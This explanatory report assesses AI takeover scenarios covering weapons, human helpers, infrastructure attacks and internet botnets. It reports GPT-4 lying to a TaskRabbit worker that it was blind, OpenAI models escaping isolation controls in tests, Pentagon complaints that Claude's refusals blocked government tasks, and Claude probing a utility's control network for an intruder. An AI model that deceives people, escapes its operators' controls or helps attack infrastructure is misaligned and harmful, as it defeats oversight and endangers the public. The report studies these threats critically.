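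Another worry is that two automated forces could react to each other so quickly that a small clash became a large one before any officer understood what was happening. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, calls this a "flash war" in *Army of None* (2018), by analogy with the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

An enemy, or an AI system acting against its operators, might also try to hijack the weapons, and how it could do so depends on their design. A remotely piloted drone has a radio link that an attacker can jam or try to take over. A fully autonomous drone may have no link in flight, which would make it hard to hack but also impossible to recall. Horowitz adds that a model running only in a distant data centre can't control such a weapon, because the weapon has to work without a connection. The software on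 board may do little more than compare pictures, and it couldn't plan a revolt. An attacker would do better to tamper with the updates, target lists or mission plans that people load before launch.

The number of weapons that share the same software and headquarters therefore matters. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the American military's scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that planners want it to begin operating by October 1, 2027. A single command could enforce better security across all the programmes. But if it also standardised the software, one break-in could affect many more weapons.

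Horowitz isn't very worried about a rogue American drone swarm, since an accountable person would have to activate it and commanders don't want unreliable weapons. Horowitz sees a bigger danger in senior leaders trusting their software too much. The Maven Smart System gathers intelligence into a dashboard for commanders and may offer increasingly specific recommendations. The Brennan Center lists Iran, Iraq, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen as places where the military has used it. Officers in the field have training and procedures to guard against misplaced trust in such tools, but Horowitz doubts that these extend to senior leaders.

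Some people also worry about machines that obey every order. In interview remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a large army of drones or robots might operate with no human soldiers deciding whom to shoot. When Schneider asked Horowitz about leaders who give unlawful orders, Horowitz replied that the issue was whether the Pentagon obeys the law and had nothing to do with AI. That seems only partly right. Some soldiers may refuse an unlawful order, but a drone would carry it out unless someone had built in a restriction, and the same leaders may be able to remove that restriction.

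### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over restrictions of that kind in 2026. Until early that year, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon had authorised for classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's contracts excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon demanded terms that allowed "any lawful use".

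In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's leading models "are simply not reliable enough" and proper oversight doesn't exist yet. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He called partly autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and said fully autonomous ones may prove critical too.

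Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon's Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*. Anthropic and the Pentagon's stated aims were therefore much the same in the near term, and they fought over who could set the limit.

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued partly about hypothetical cases. In one, an intercontinental missile is flying towards the United States, and the military wants Claude's help to shoot it down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the two sides gave very different accounts of that conversation. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports other cases that the officer, Emil Michael, described later. They included a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond,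 and a laser that shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are asleep. Michael said Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm. He rejected this approach because nobody could predict every use for the next 20 years.

These cases also show how loose the term "fully autonomous weapons" was. Anthropic defined them as weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate choosing and attacking targets. The Phalanx gun, which navies have used for decades, comes close to that description in its automatic mode. Horowitz thought Anthropic was probably right about the limits of language models, but criticised the term because nobody knows what it means. Horowitz also said the Pentagon wasn't trying to build weapons around language models at the time.

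Michael feared that a model would stop working in the middle of a war because, as Fortune quoted him, "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened". Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which cut it off from defence work, and Anthropic sued.

Courts have divided over the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found unlawful retaliation (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In its opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The court also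 wrote that Claude could be deployed to identify a military target and launch a strike independently. A reader could easily mistake this possible use for an existing weapon.

Seventeen former officials have asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear Anthropic's case. They argue that the Pentagon has not reconciled its demand on lethal autonomous weapons with the U.S. commitment to follow international law in military AI (brief quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely.

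### Why a robot army is the wrong bottleneck

Robots have improved quickly. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. General-purpose language models can now also control robots. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tested how well several of them could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

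These results are impressive, but they are far from showing that robots could work as an army. The Mercedes trial was a proof of concept in a factory, where engineers control the lighting, the parts and the floor. A 96% success rate also falls quickly over a long job. A robot that completes each step 96% of the time would finish a ten-step task about two times in three. The language models' result comes from a simulation, where falls cause no damage.

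Robots would also need electricity, spare parts and factories, all of which depend on people. To maintain a robot army, an AI system would have to keep those people working for it or replace them in mines, power stations and workshops.

There is reason to worry even before robots improve, because an armed drone needs no hands or legs and factories already make drones in huge numbers. An AI system could also try to get a person to do tasks that require hands.

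### Acting through people

Writers on loss of control have long assumed that an AI system would begin with human helpers. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the subject, imagined a system that orders materials from laboratories by email and finds a person it can pay, blackmail or fool into putting them together. The laboratory part of the scenario skips many difficult steps, but finding a helper is one of the more ordinary steps.

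Human criminals and spies already work this way. In March 2024, a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. Their ringleader had taken the job from Russia's Wagner Group over the messaging app Telegram. Deception can work on careful employees too. The same year, a worker at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with AI-generated imitations of colleagues. Both cases show that someone who never appears in person can get strangers to cause real damage. But people planned both crimes, so neither is evidence that an AI system would attempt anything similar.

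An AI system that relied on human helpers would also face serious obstacles. Helpers ask questions, lose interest, steal the money and talk to the police. Police can also catch them, as they did the London arsonists. A stranger hired online would not have access to a missile store or a laboratory, and an employee who did would be more likely to notice an odd request. The AI system would also need money, and banks check who their customers are. A plan that needed only one errand might overcome these obstacles, but one that needed hundreds of people to keep a secret for months would be much harder to carry out, unless each person saw only a harmless-looking part of it.

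### What happened in the CAPTCHA test

The most famous evidence for this route is a test of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Headlines reported that the model had hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, and had lied by saying it was blind. CAPTCHAs are puzzles, often made of pictures, that websites use to keep programs out. Vice wrote that the model had deceived a real human "in order to get what it wanted done".

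The testers gave the model its goal. They worked at ARC Evals, now called METR, and later published a transcript in *The TaskRabbit example*. They told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account at 2Captcha, a service that solves the puzzles for a fee. They also gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it.

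GPT-4 had no working web browser, so it wrote commands and a researcher carried them out, clicking, typing and describing the screen in text, and making allowances when a command was unclear. The model wrote the job advert, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account. Another CAPTCHA then blocked the login. The model proposed passing the puzzle to a copy of itself, which would have been no better at it, so the researcher replaced that step with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

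The worker solved one puzzle, and a second appeared. When the worker jokingly asked whether the customer was a robot, the model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse. It then claimed to have a vision impairment, which nobody had told it to say. The worker sent the second answer, but the puzzle had timed out by the time the model submitted it, and the researcher ended the test.

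The headlines were right about the lie, and the worker was a real person, unlike the invented engineer in Anthropic's blackmail test. AI Incident Database's *TaskRabbit worker* lists the worker as harmed by the incident. But the headlines left out who chose the task, who paid, who operated the browser and who supplied the crucial hint, and that the model never got into the account. In *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, the newsletter writer thinkingaides found most of this by asking how a program that couldn't pass a CAPTCHA had paid anyone. A second article, *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, quotes a later retelling that calls the hiring perhaps the "most frightening" part of the tests and doesn't mention the debit card.

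The testers helped GPT-4 past obstacles that seemed trivial because they wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models, not to show that GPT-4 could do all this alone. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), they used a stricter method and did not help agents that got stuck. Those agents completed only the easiest of 12 tasks.

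The correction is going out of date because it describes the software of 2023. Today's agents come with browsers, and today's models can read images, so an agent would no longer need much of the researcher's help. The $250 card therefore doesn't prove that today's AI systems can't hire people, though an agent would still need money and accounts, which it would have to earn, steal or get from someone.

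### Physical harm without a body

Software can hurt people even though it has no body, contrary to what people who find all these stories silly often say. In 2018 and 2019, a program on Boeing's 737 MAX repeatedly pushed down the noses of two airliners because a single faulty sensor on each plane wrongly indicated that it was climbing too steeply. The crashes killed 346 people. The program was simple, had no goals of its own and did not have to break into anything, because engineers had connected it to the controls.

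Software needs some link to the physical world to act on it, so an inspector assessing what a particular AI system could damage would list the machines it can command, the accounts it can spend from and the people who follow its advice. The list for a homework chatbot would be short, but it would include the student who follows the chatbot's advice.

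## Could an AI system shut down power, water and transport?

In the popular story about power, water and transport, a single break-in soon blacks out the whole country. The film *Live Free or Die Hard* (2007) shows a small team of hackers stopping traffic, phones, banks and electricity across the United States in about a day. Newer versions of the story replace the hackers with an AI system and keep the rest of the plot.

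Large grids sometimes collapse. In August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power after lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and a software fault disabled the control room's alarms. On April 28, 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Investigators found no attacker behind either blackout. Engineers restored most of the power within two days in 2003 and by the next morning in 2025.

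A vast blackout is therefore plausible. The errors are in how the stories say a break-in would cause one and how long it would last. The United States has three main grids rather than one, and thousands of companies run parts of them with different equipment.

### Office networks, control systems and safety systems

A power or water company usually has at least three layers of computers. Most intrusions start in the office network, which handles email, bills and staff records and connects to the internet. An intruder there can steal customer data or lock the files and demand a ransom, but the billing software has no command for opening a valve.

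The industrial control system is a separate layer from the office network. Its controllers, small rugged computers often called PLCs, read sensors and switch equipment on and off while operators watch on screens. An intruder has to cross from the office network into this one and then has to know what the equipment does, because being able to open a valve is of little use without knowing which pipe it is on.

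Safety systems, the last layer of defense, stop a machine or cut off a power line when pressure, temperature or current passes a limit. Some, such as relief valves, contain no software. In 2017, intruders got into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, but they made a mistake that caused the controllers to shut the plant down. If they had succeeded, the plant could have kept running in a dangerous state without its automatic protection.

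Designs that prevent accidents can make stoppages easier to cause. In August 2023, someone in Poland broadcast false emergency stop signals by radio and halted about 20 trains. The trains stopped as designed, which delayed passengers but hurt nobody.

An attack on the office network can also stop a physical service without reaching the equipment that runs it. In May 2021 criminals locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the American East Coast. The company itself shut the pipeline as a precaution, and drivers emptied petrol stations during the days it stayed closed.

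Lasting damage is harder to cause than a stoppage. If an intruder opens a circuit breaker, an engineer can close it again, but a large transformer that burns out may take more than a year to replace. Software can cause lasting damage in principle. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory showed this in a 2007 test when they wrecked a diesel generator using only commands. But an attacker must get past the protective equipment, and do so at many sites to keep a whole region without power.

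### Stuxnet and the attacks on Ukraine's grid

The three best-documented attacks on industrial equipment took place before AI could write useful code.

| Attack | Preparation | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | Several years | Damaged about 1,000 uranium centrifuges | Iran replaced the machines within months |
| Ukraine, December 23, 2015 | At least six months inside the companies' networks | Cut power to about 225,000 customers | One to six hours, with control systems impaired for months |
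| Ukraine, December 17, 2016 | Probably months | Cut about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity use | A little over an hour |

Stuxnet was a program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by changing their speed while it showed the operators normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The journalist Kim Zetter tells its history in *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014). The plant's control systems were not connected to outside networks, and the program probably reached them on USB sticks that people carried in. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant, and they reportedly tested the program on real centrifuges.

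Stuxnet also spread to about 100,000 computers outside its target, according to the security company Symantec. It damaged equipment at one plant and nowhere else, because its makers had written it to act only on a particular arrangement of machines.

The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid began with emails to office staff at three regional electricity companies. Over the following months, the attackers stole passwords and learned how the operators worked. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) describes the final step, in which the attackers used the companies' own control software to open breakers, then disabled computers and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the outage. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand.

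The 2016 attack used a program that could operate the breakers itself. It hit a single transmission substation, and engineers again restored power by hand. The attackers may have wanted more than a short outage. Joe Slowik, an analyst at the industrial security firm Dragos, argued in 2019 that they had also tried to disable protective relays so that restoring power would damage equipment. That part of the attack failed because of errors in the program.

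The governments and military units behind these attacks had money, skilled staff and time, and the longest blackout lasted six hours. Russian missiles and drones have since cut off power to millions of Ukrainians at a time, often with damage that takes weeks or months to repair. Future cyberattacks could be worse than past ones, since the 2016 attack came closer to causing lasting damage than its one-hour outage suggests. But the past attacks give a sense of how much work it takes to turn an intrusion into a blackout.

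### Air gaps and "one click from collapse"

Thousands of industrial controllers are connected to the internet. Many people who find the blackout story silly say that critical systems aren't, but that is true only of some systems. In August 2026 five American agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), warned about attackers who were looking for internet-connected controllers. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) lists energy, water, chemicals and food among the industries that the attackers targeted most.

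The owners may believe in an air gap that no longer exists. A contractor who maintains the equipment may have set up remote access, and the agencies warned that owners "may not realize that their systems are exposed and at risk". In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, interprets the warning more strongly, to mean that most users don't know. Even a real air gap only makes an attack harder, as Stuxnet demonstrated 16 years ago.

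The opposite error is to assume that an attacker who controls any one connected device can shut down services across the whole country. A water utility's exposed controller may run only one pump, and a neighboring utility may use a different make of controller. To black out a large region, an attacker would need to hit many sites at about the same time, or find the few whose loss would overload the rest. Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of their largest power plants and lines, but these plans can fail, as they did in the blackouts of 2003 and 2025.

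Recovery is probably the weakest part of the reassuring case. Ukrainian engineers restored power quickly because they could work by hand, and many modern operators may not be able to do so for long. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, summarises an industry coalition's report that cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The coalition represents companies with an interest in security spending, but the figure fits a long trend of replacing staff with automation.

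### What AI had changed by December 2026

AI has mainly made attacks faster, cheaper and more frequent. On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre said the attacks were not novel and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

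If attackers can try ten times as many targets for the same money, they will break into roughly ten times as many, even if their methods never improve. Small water utilities are among the organisations least likely to have good security practices.

The FBI issued its own warning on December 5. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide. The attackers used AI agents for most stages of a break-in, from finding targets to stealing data. The agents quickly changed requests that failed and used passwords they found along the way. The FBI recommended that organisations automate their first responses, such as cancelling stolen passwords, because people may react too slowly.

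Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI wrote "super intelligence" because an executive order tells agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The term can mislead readers because in AI research it means a system far more capable than any human, while the FBI was describing criminals and spies with automated hacking tools. "Critical infrastructure" can also mislead, since the official list of sectors includes government offices. The FBI mentioned stolen data but no damage to physical equipment. Skinner adds that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them at infrastructure organisations.

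AI also finds software flaws at an unprecedented rate. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 in November 2026, nearly 20 times the number a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. But because the total number of recorded flaws doubled, the number exploited roughly doubled too.

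Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws before attackers do, but they then have to fix them. Industrial operators are slow to do this because a plant may have to stop production to update a controller, and some old controllers can't take updates at all. The August advisory sensibly recommends both applying critical patches as soon as possible and testing every update before using it, but testing delays patching.

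### AI-assisted attacks on industrial systems

The most detailed public case is a break-in at the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. The unknown intruder was already using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government bodies. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the operation and published its findings in *AI in the Breach*.

The intruder had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. After the first break-in, the intruder asked Claude to explore the utility's office network. Claude found a server that connected this network to the control system, identified it as important and looked for a way in. It searched the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder got into the control system.

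Claude did most of the technical work in this attack, including writing a 17,000-line program and improving it as parts of it failed. Work that would normally take days or weeks took hours. Claude also supplied industrial knowledge that the intruder seems to have lacked. A lack of such knowledge used to keep most criminals away from this kind of equipment. The attempt still failed at a single login page protected by a decent password.

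Dragos concluded that AI systems that disrupt infrastructure by themselves were "not currently observed" in real attacks, and that the models had contributed no new methods specific to industrial equipment. The company sells industrial security and has a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger, which makes its conclusion somewhat more credible. But it was describing the models of early 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

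The attacks behind the August advisory went further and reached the controllers themselves. The targeted product models included safety controllers. The attackers used AI to write programs that could read and change data on exposed devices, and disguised the programs as ordinary monitoring software. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA judged that the attackers were probably exploring their targets and preparing to disrupt them later.

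A spokesperson for Siemens, which makes the controllers, was quoted by TechCentral.ie as saying that the company had not identified increased attack levels or unknown vulnerabilities in its products. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University described the activity as mainly exploration and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. Proctor, however, told Greig that the activity was "the first half of an effects operation" and that the second half would be cheap. These accounts are compatible, since attackers may prepare quietly for a long time without doing damage.

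A few weeks before the advisory, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions that officials linked to Iran. Greig doesn't report that AI played a part in those intrusions. In September, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covered research tests in which Claude helped to develop attack strategies against controllers that water utilities use.

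None of these accounts describes an attack in which AI helped to cut off anyone's power or water. In each of the real cases, people chose the targets and gave the orders, so these were cases of misuse. A story about an AI system that attacks the grid on its own needs a reason for the attack and a way for the system to escape its operators, on top of all the difficulties that human attackers face.

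### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

RAND has rehearsed what the American government might do if an AI system shut down power, water and transport. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which began in spring 2025. Participants played members of the National Security Council and had to agree on advice for the president, while a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

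The crisis began when a huge cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through networks around the world and were taking over factories. The agents didn't communicate, and their motives were unknown.

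Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and seven of those had held top posts. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All the participants in the last run were officials, but only one of the 12 in the third was.

The players struggled most with who was behind the attack. If China was responsible, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example against Taiwan. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. Since they could hardly do both, they looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

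The players also found they didn't know what to switch off. Nobody had a list of the most vulnerable equipment, so they fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors. They doubted that the government could order a selective shutdown of machines owned by private companies, some of them foreign. In two runs they argued about whether to ask citizens to destroy dangerous machines. Some thought this might be necessary, while others feared that people would smash equipment the country needed for recovery.

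From these discussions Smith and colleagues drew up a list of things the government might prepare:

- experts who can quickly analyse an AI system and trace an attack, probably with help from AI companies
- plans and switches for shutting down particular machines
- backups for essential services, and communications that would survive the attack
- a private channel to China for this kind of emergency

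Another RAND team had found similar gaps. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) noted that there is no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

The exercise is evidence of how officials might react to such an attack, but it did not test whether the attack could happen. The researchers wrote the takeover into the script and asked what came next. Some players thought a rogue AI might be nearly impossible to stop, but they were responding to a scenario in which it had already spread everywhere. Citing the exercise as a finding that AI could seize the country's infrastructure treats its premise as a result. The recommendations depend less on that premise, because most would also help against human attackers or a bad storm.

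### The outages of November 2026

A series of large systems failed within a week in November 2026, giving Americans reason to ask what was to blame. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) lists most of the failures and the causes their operators gave. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) also covers the Microsoft failure.

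| Date | What failed | Cause the operator gave |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 or 12 | Microsoft email and office services | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft had begun installing in the summer |
| November 13 | Flights across the United States | Cable replacement in Arkansas, which flooded an older system with data |
| November 16 | Transactions at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| November 16 | United Airlines departures | A "technology issue" |
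| November 17 | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
| November 17 | Sign-ins at the hotel company Marriott | A technical issue |
| November 17 | A classified NSA network | Problems during routine maintenance |

Microsoft's services were down for almost 24 hours, and airlines cancelled 12,462 flights on November 13, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). Reports differ on when the Microsoft outage began, but the company dated it to November 12 in its own review.

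Many people assumed an attack had caused the outages. *Six Days in November* (Grech, 2026) describes viral videos that linked them to Iranian sabotage of supermarket freezers in Europe and called the events cyber war, without offering evidence. The newsletter writer Jay Kuo gave a more careful account in *Patch Me If You Can* (2026), but opened with a reference to the Terminator films, calling it "a Skynet preview kind of week". The Straits Times reported in *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’* (2026) that President Trump said "It's fine", while Senators Josh Hawley and Jack Reed wanted a fuller explanation.

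Officials said they had "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that hackers had caused them, and Microsoft said its failure did not come from AI or agents. Outsiders can't check much of this, especially at the NSA, and companies are reluctant to admit break-ins. But the outages also had quite different causes, including work in Arkansas to replace copper wire with fibre, which makes it unlikely that one attacker planned them all.

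Attacks did take place in the same period. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that hackers breached an unclassified CIA system, and Skinner reports a security incident at the Department of Agriculture. Neither incident explains the grounded flights or the bank delays, but it would be wrong to conclude from the official denials that there were no attacks.

AI's link to the outages seems to have been indirect. In October AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not "come back up" as expected after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency's phrase, "routine maintenance", could describe the same work, although it doesn't explain the hurry.

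Commentators soon stretched this explanation to cover the whole week. The Straits Times reported that experts saw the surge in patches as a likely cause of some of the outages, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke of "short-term disruption" from patching. But Clayton's statement covers only the NSA. Microsoft didn't explain the purpose of the network fix that caused its defect, and the purpose of the Apple update is also unknown. The flights were grounded because of new cables. Hurried patching is a far better explanation than an AI attack, but on the public evidence it clearly accounts for one outage and perhaps two or three others.

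### The CrowdStrike failure of 2024

A single fault can stop many organisations at once. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. The update called for 21 pieces of data, but the program on the computers supplied only 20, and the mismatch made the machines crash. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices failed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

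CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't help computers that had already crashed and couldn't restart. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time, often in person. Most were working again within ten days, and the power grid stayed on throughout.

In 2024 the machines failed within the same couple of hours and all ran the same security program, so engineers quickly found the common cause. The failures of November 2026, by contrast, were spread over most of a week and shared no known component.

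CrowdStrike's program could do so much harm because customers had given it deep access to their computers and let it update itself. An attacker who took over such an update system would have the same reach. Russian military hackers did this in June 2017, when they hid a destructive program called NotPetya in updates to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread far beyond Ukraine and halted port terminals belonging to the shipping company Maersk, which had to reinstall 45,000 computers. The American government put the total damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya is the closest recorded case to the popular story of one break-in that stops everything, and it spread through a trusted supplier and thousands of ordinary office computers.

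## Could an AI system take over the internet?

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei warned of an attack that could cost more than ten times as much as NotPetya and reach the whole internet. *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* ("How frightening is Amodei's 'botnet' really?"), an explainer from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that posts on X about the essay had more than 70 million views within three days.

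### The warning and its headlines

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to slow down and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up AI development. The second was an incident in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models escaped their isolation controls during internal security tests and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

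Amodei accepted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. His concern was a later swarm of agents that would be more capable but just as misaligned, meaning that it would pursue aims its developers did not intend. He worried that within 6 to 12 months "such a swarm could" become capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", and that the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

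Editors shortened this sentence in different ways. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quoted most of it in the headline but began after the words "it's my worry that". TechSpot's *Anthropic CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* (2026) replaced the 6 to 12 months with "soon". Axios's *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) didn't mention the internet in its headline, and its summary line gave only the early end of the range. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) also left the internet out of its headline. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) kept the full range and printed the whole sentence in the article.

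None of these headlines is badly wrong, and the ones that mention the internet mostly keep Amodei's "could". People who read only the headlines would miss the word "such", which limits the warning to a swarm that didn't exist yet. They might also mistake a claim about what a swarm could do for a prediction.

The Associated Press story *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) makes a more technical mistake when it explains a botnet as "a network of AI bots linked together with malware". The bots in a botnet are hijacked computers, and they need not contain any AI. A reader who accepts the AP's definition will imagine millions of AI programs, which would need far more computing power than millions of hijacked cameras.

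### How large botnets get

An attacker builds a botnet by infecting many devices with a small program that waits for instructions over the internet. The devices usually keep working, so their owners notice nothing. The operator can order all the devices to flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. Operators also use botnets to send spam and steal information, or rent them to other criminals.

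Mirai, the best-known botnet of cameras and routers, appeared in 2016. It infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and peaked at over 600,000 that November, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网). In October 2016, attackers used it against Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and people had trouble reaching Twitter, Netflix and many other sites for much of a day. In March 2026, the United States, Germany and Canada acted together against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices in total. The largest official figure is probably for 911 S5, a botnet that American prosecutors linked in 2024 to more than 19 million internet addresses.

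An estimated 20 billion or so devices are connected to the internet. Three million is about one in 7,000 of them. Even 19 million would be only about one in 1,000, and that figure probably overstates the number of devices, because a device can have several addresses over time.

Botnets stop growing for several reasons:

- A program that exploits one flaw works only on devices that have the flaw. Mirai mostly got in through factory passwords that owners had never changed, so it could do nothing to a device with a good password.
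- Devices drop out. Mirai lived in temporary memory and disappeared when an owner restarted the device, although an unprotected one could soon catch it again.
- Criminals compete for the same devices, and some botnet programs remove their rivals.
- A botnet large enough to cause serious trouble attracts police and security companies, who look for the servers that send out the orders.

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks that connect to each other by agreement. Separate companies, universities and governments run these networks with different equipment, so there is no central computer for an AI system to capture.

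An AI system could weaken some of these limits. Mirai tried the same short list of tricks on every device, whereas an agent can look at each target and choose a method to suit it. When owners fix one flaw, the agent can search for another. This is presumably why Amodei wrote of a "persistent" botnet, and it is the strongest technical reason to think future botnets could be larger than past ones.

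### What "take over" could mean

Sabin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Amodei gave few details of how a takeover would happen. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that it would be more useful to ask "what 'take over' means operationally". The phrase could mean at least five things, and some of them have already happened on a smaller scale.

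| Possible meaning | Closest precedent | What an attacker would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Control millions of devices | 911 S5 and other botnets | Nothing new, since criminals already do this |
| Stop many large services for a time | The attack on Dyn in 2016, and CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 | A way to keep them down while engineers repair them |
| Control the updates that software companies send to customers | NotPetya in 2017 | Access to several major suppliers at once |
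| Read or redirect most traffic | A Pakistani company's mistake in 2008, which cut off YouTube for about two hours | Control of thousands of network operators, and the keys to encrypted traffic |
| Control every connected device | None | A usable flaw in every kind of device |

Amodei's damage estimate doesn't depend on the last row, so the rest of his sentence could turn out to be right even if "entire", its weakest word, is wrong. The world economy produces a little over $300 billion of goods and services a day, so an attack that cost the world one day's output would do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attacker might manage that by stopping banks, ports and cloud services for a week or two, with most of the world's devices untouched.

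An attacker also has a reason to keep the internet working. A botnet's operator sends orders over it, and a swarm's agents use it to communicate if they run in different places. Bringing the whole network down would cut attackers off from their own machines. An AI system that wanted to keep running would probably do better to stay quiet, and a quiet botnet would not resemble the attacks shown in films.

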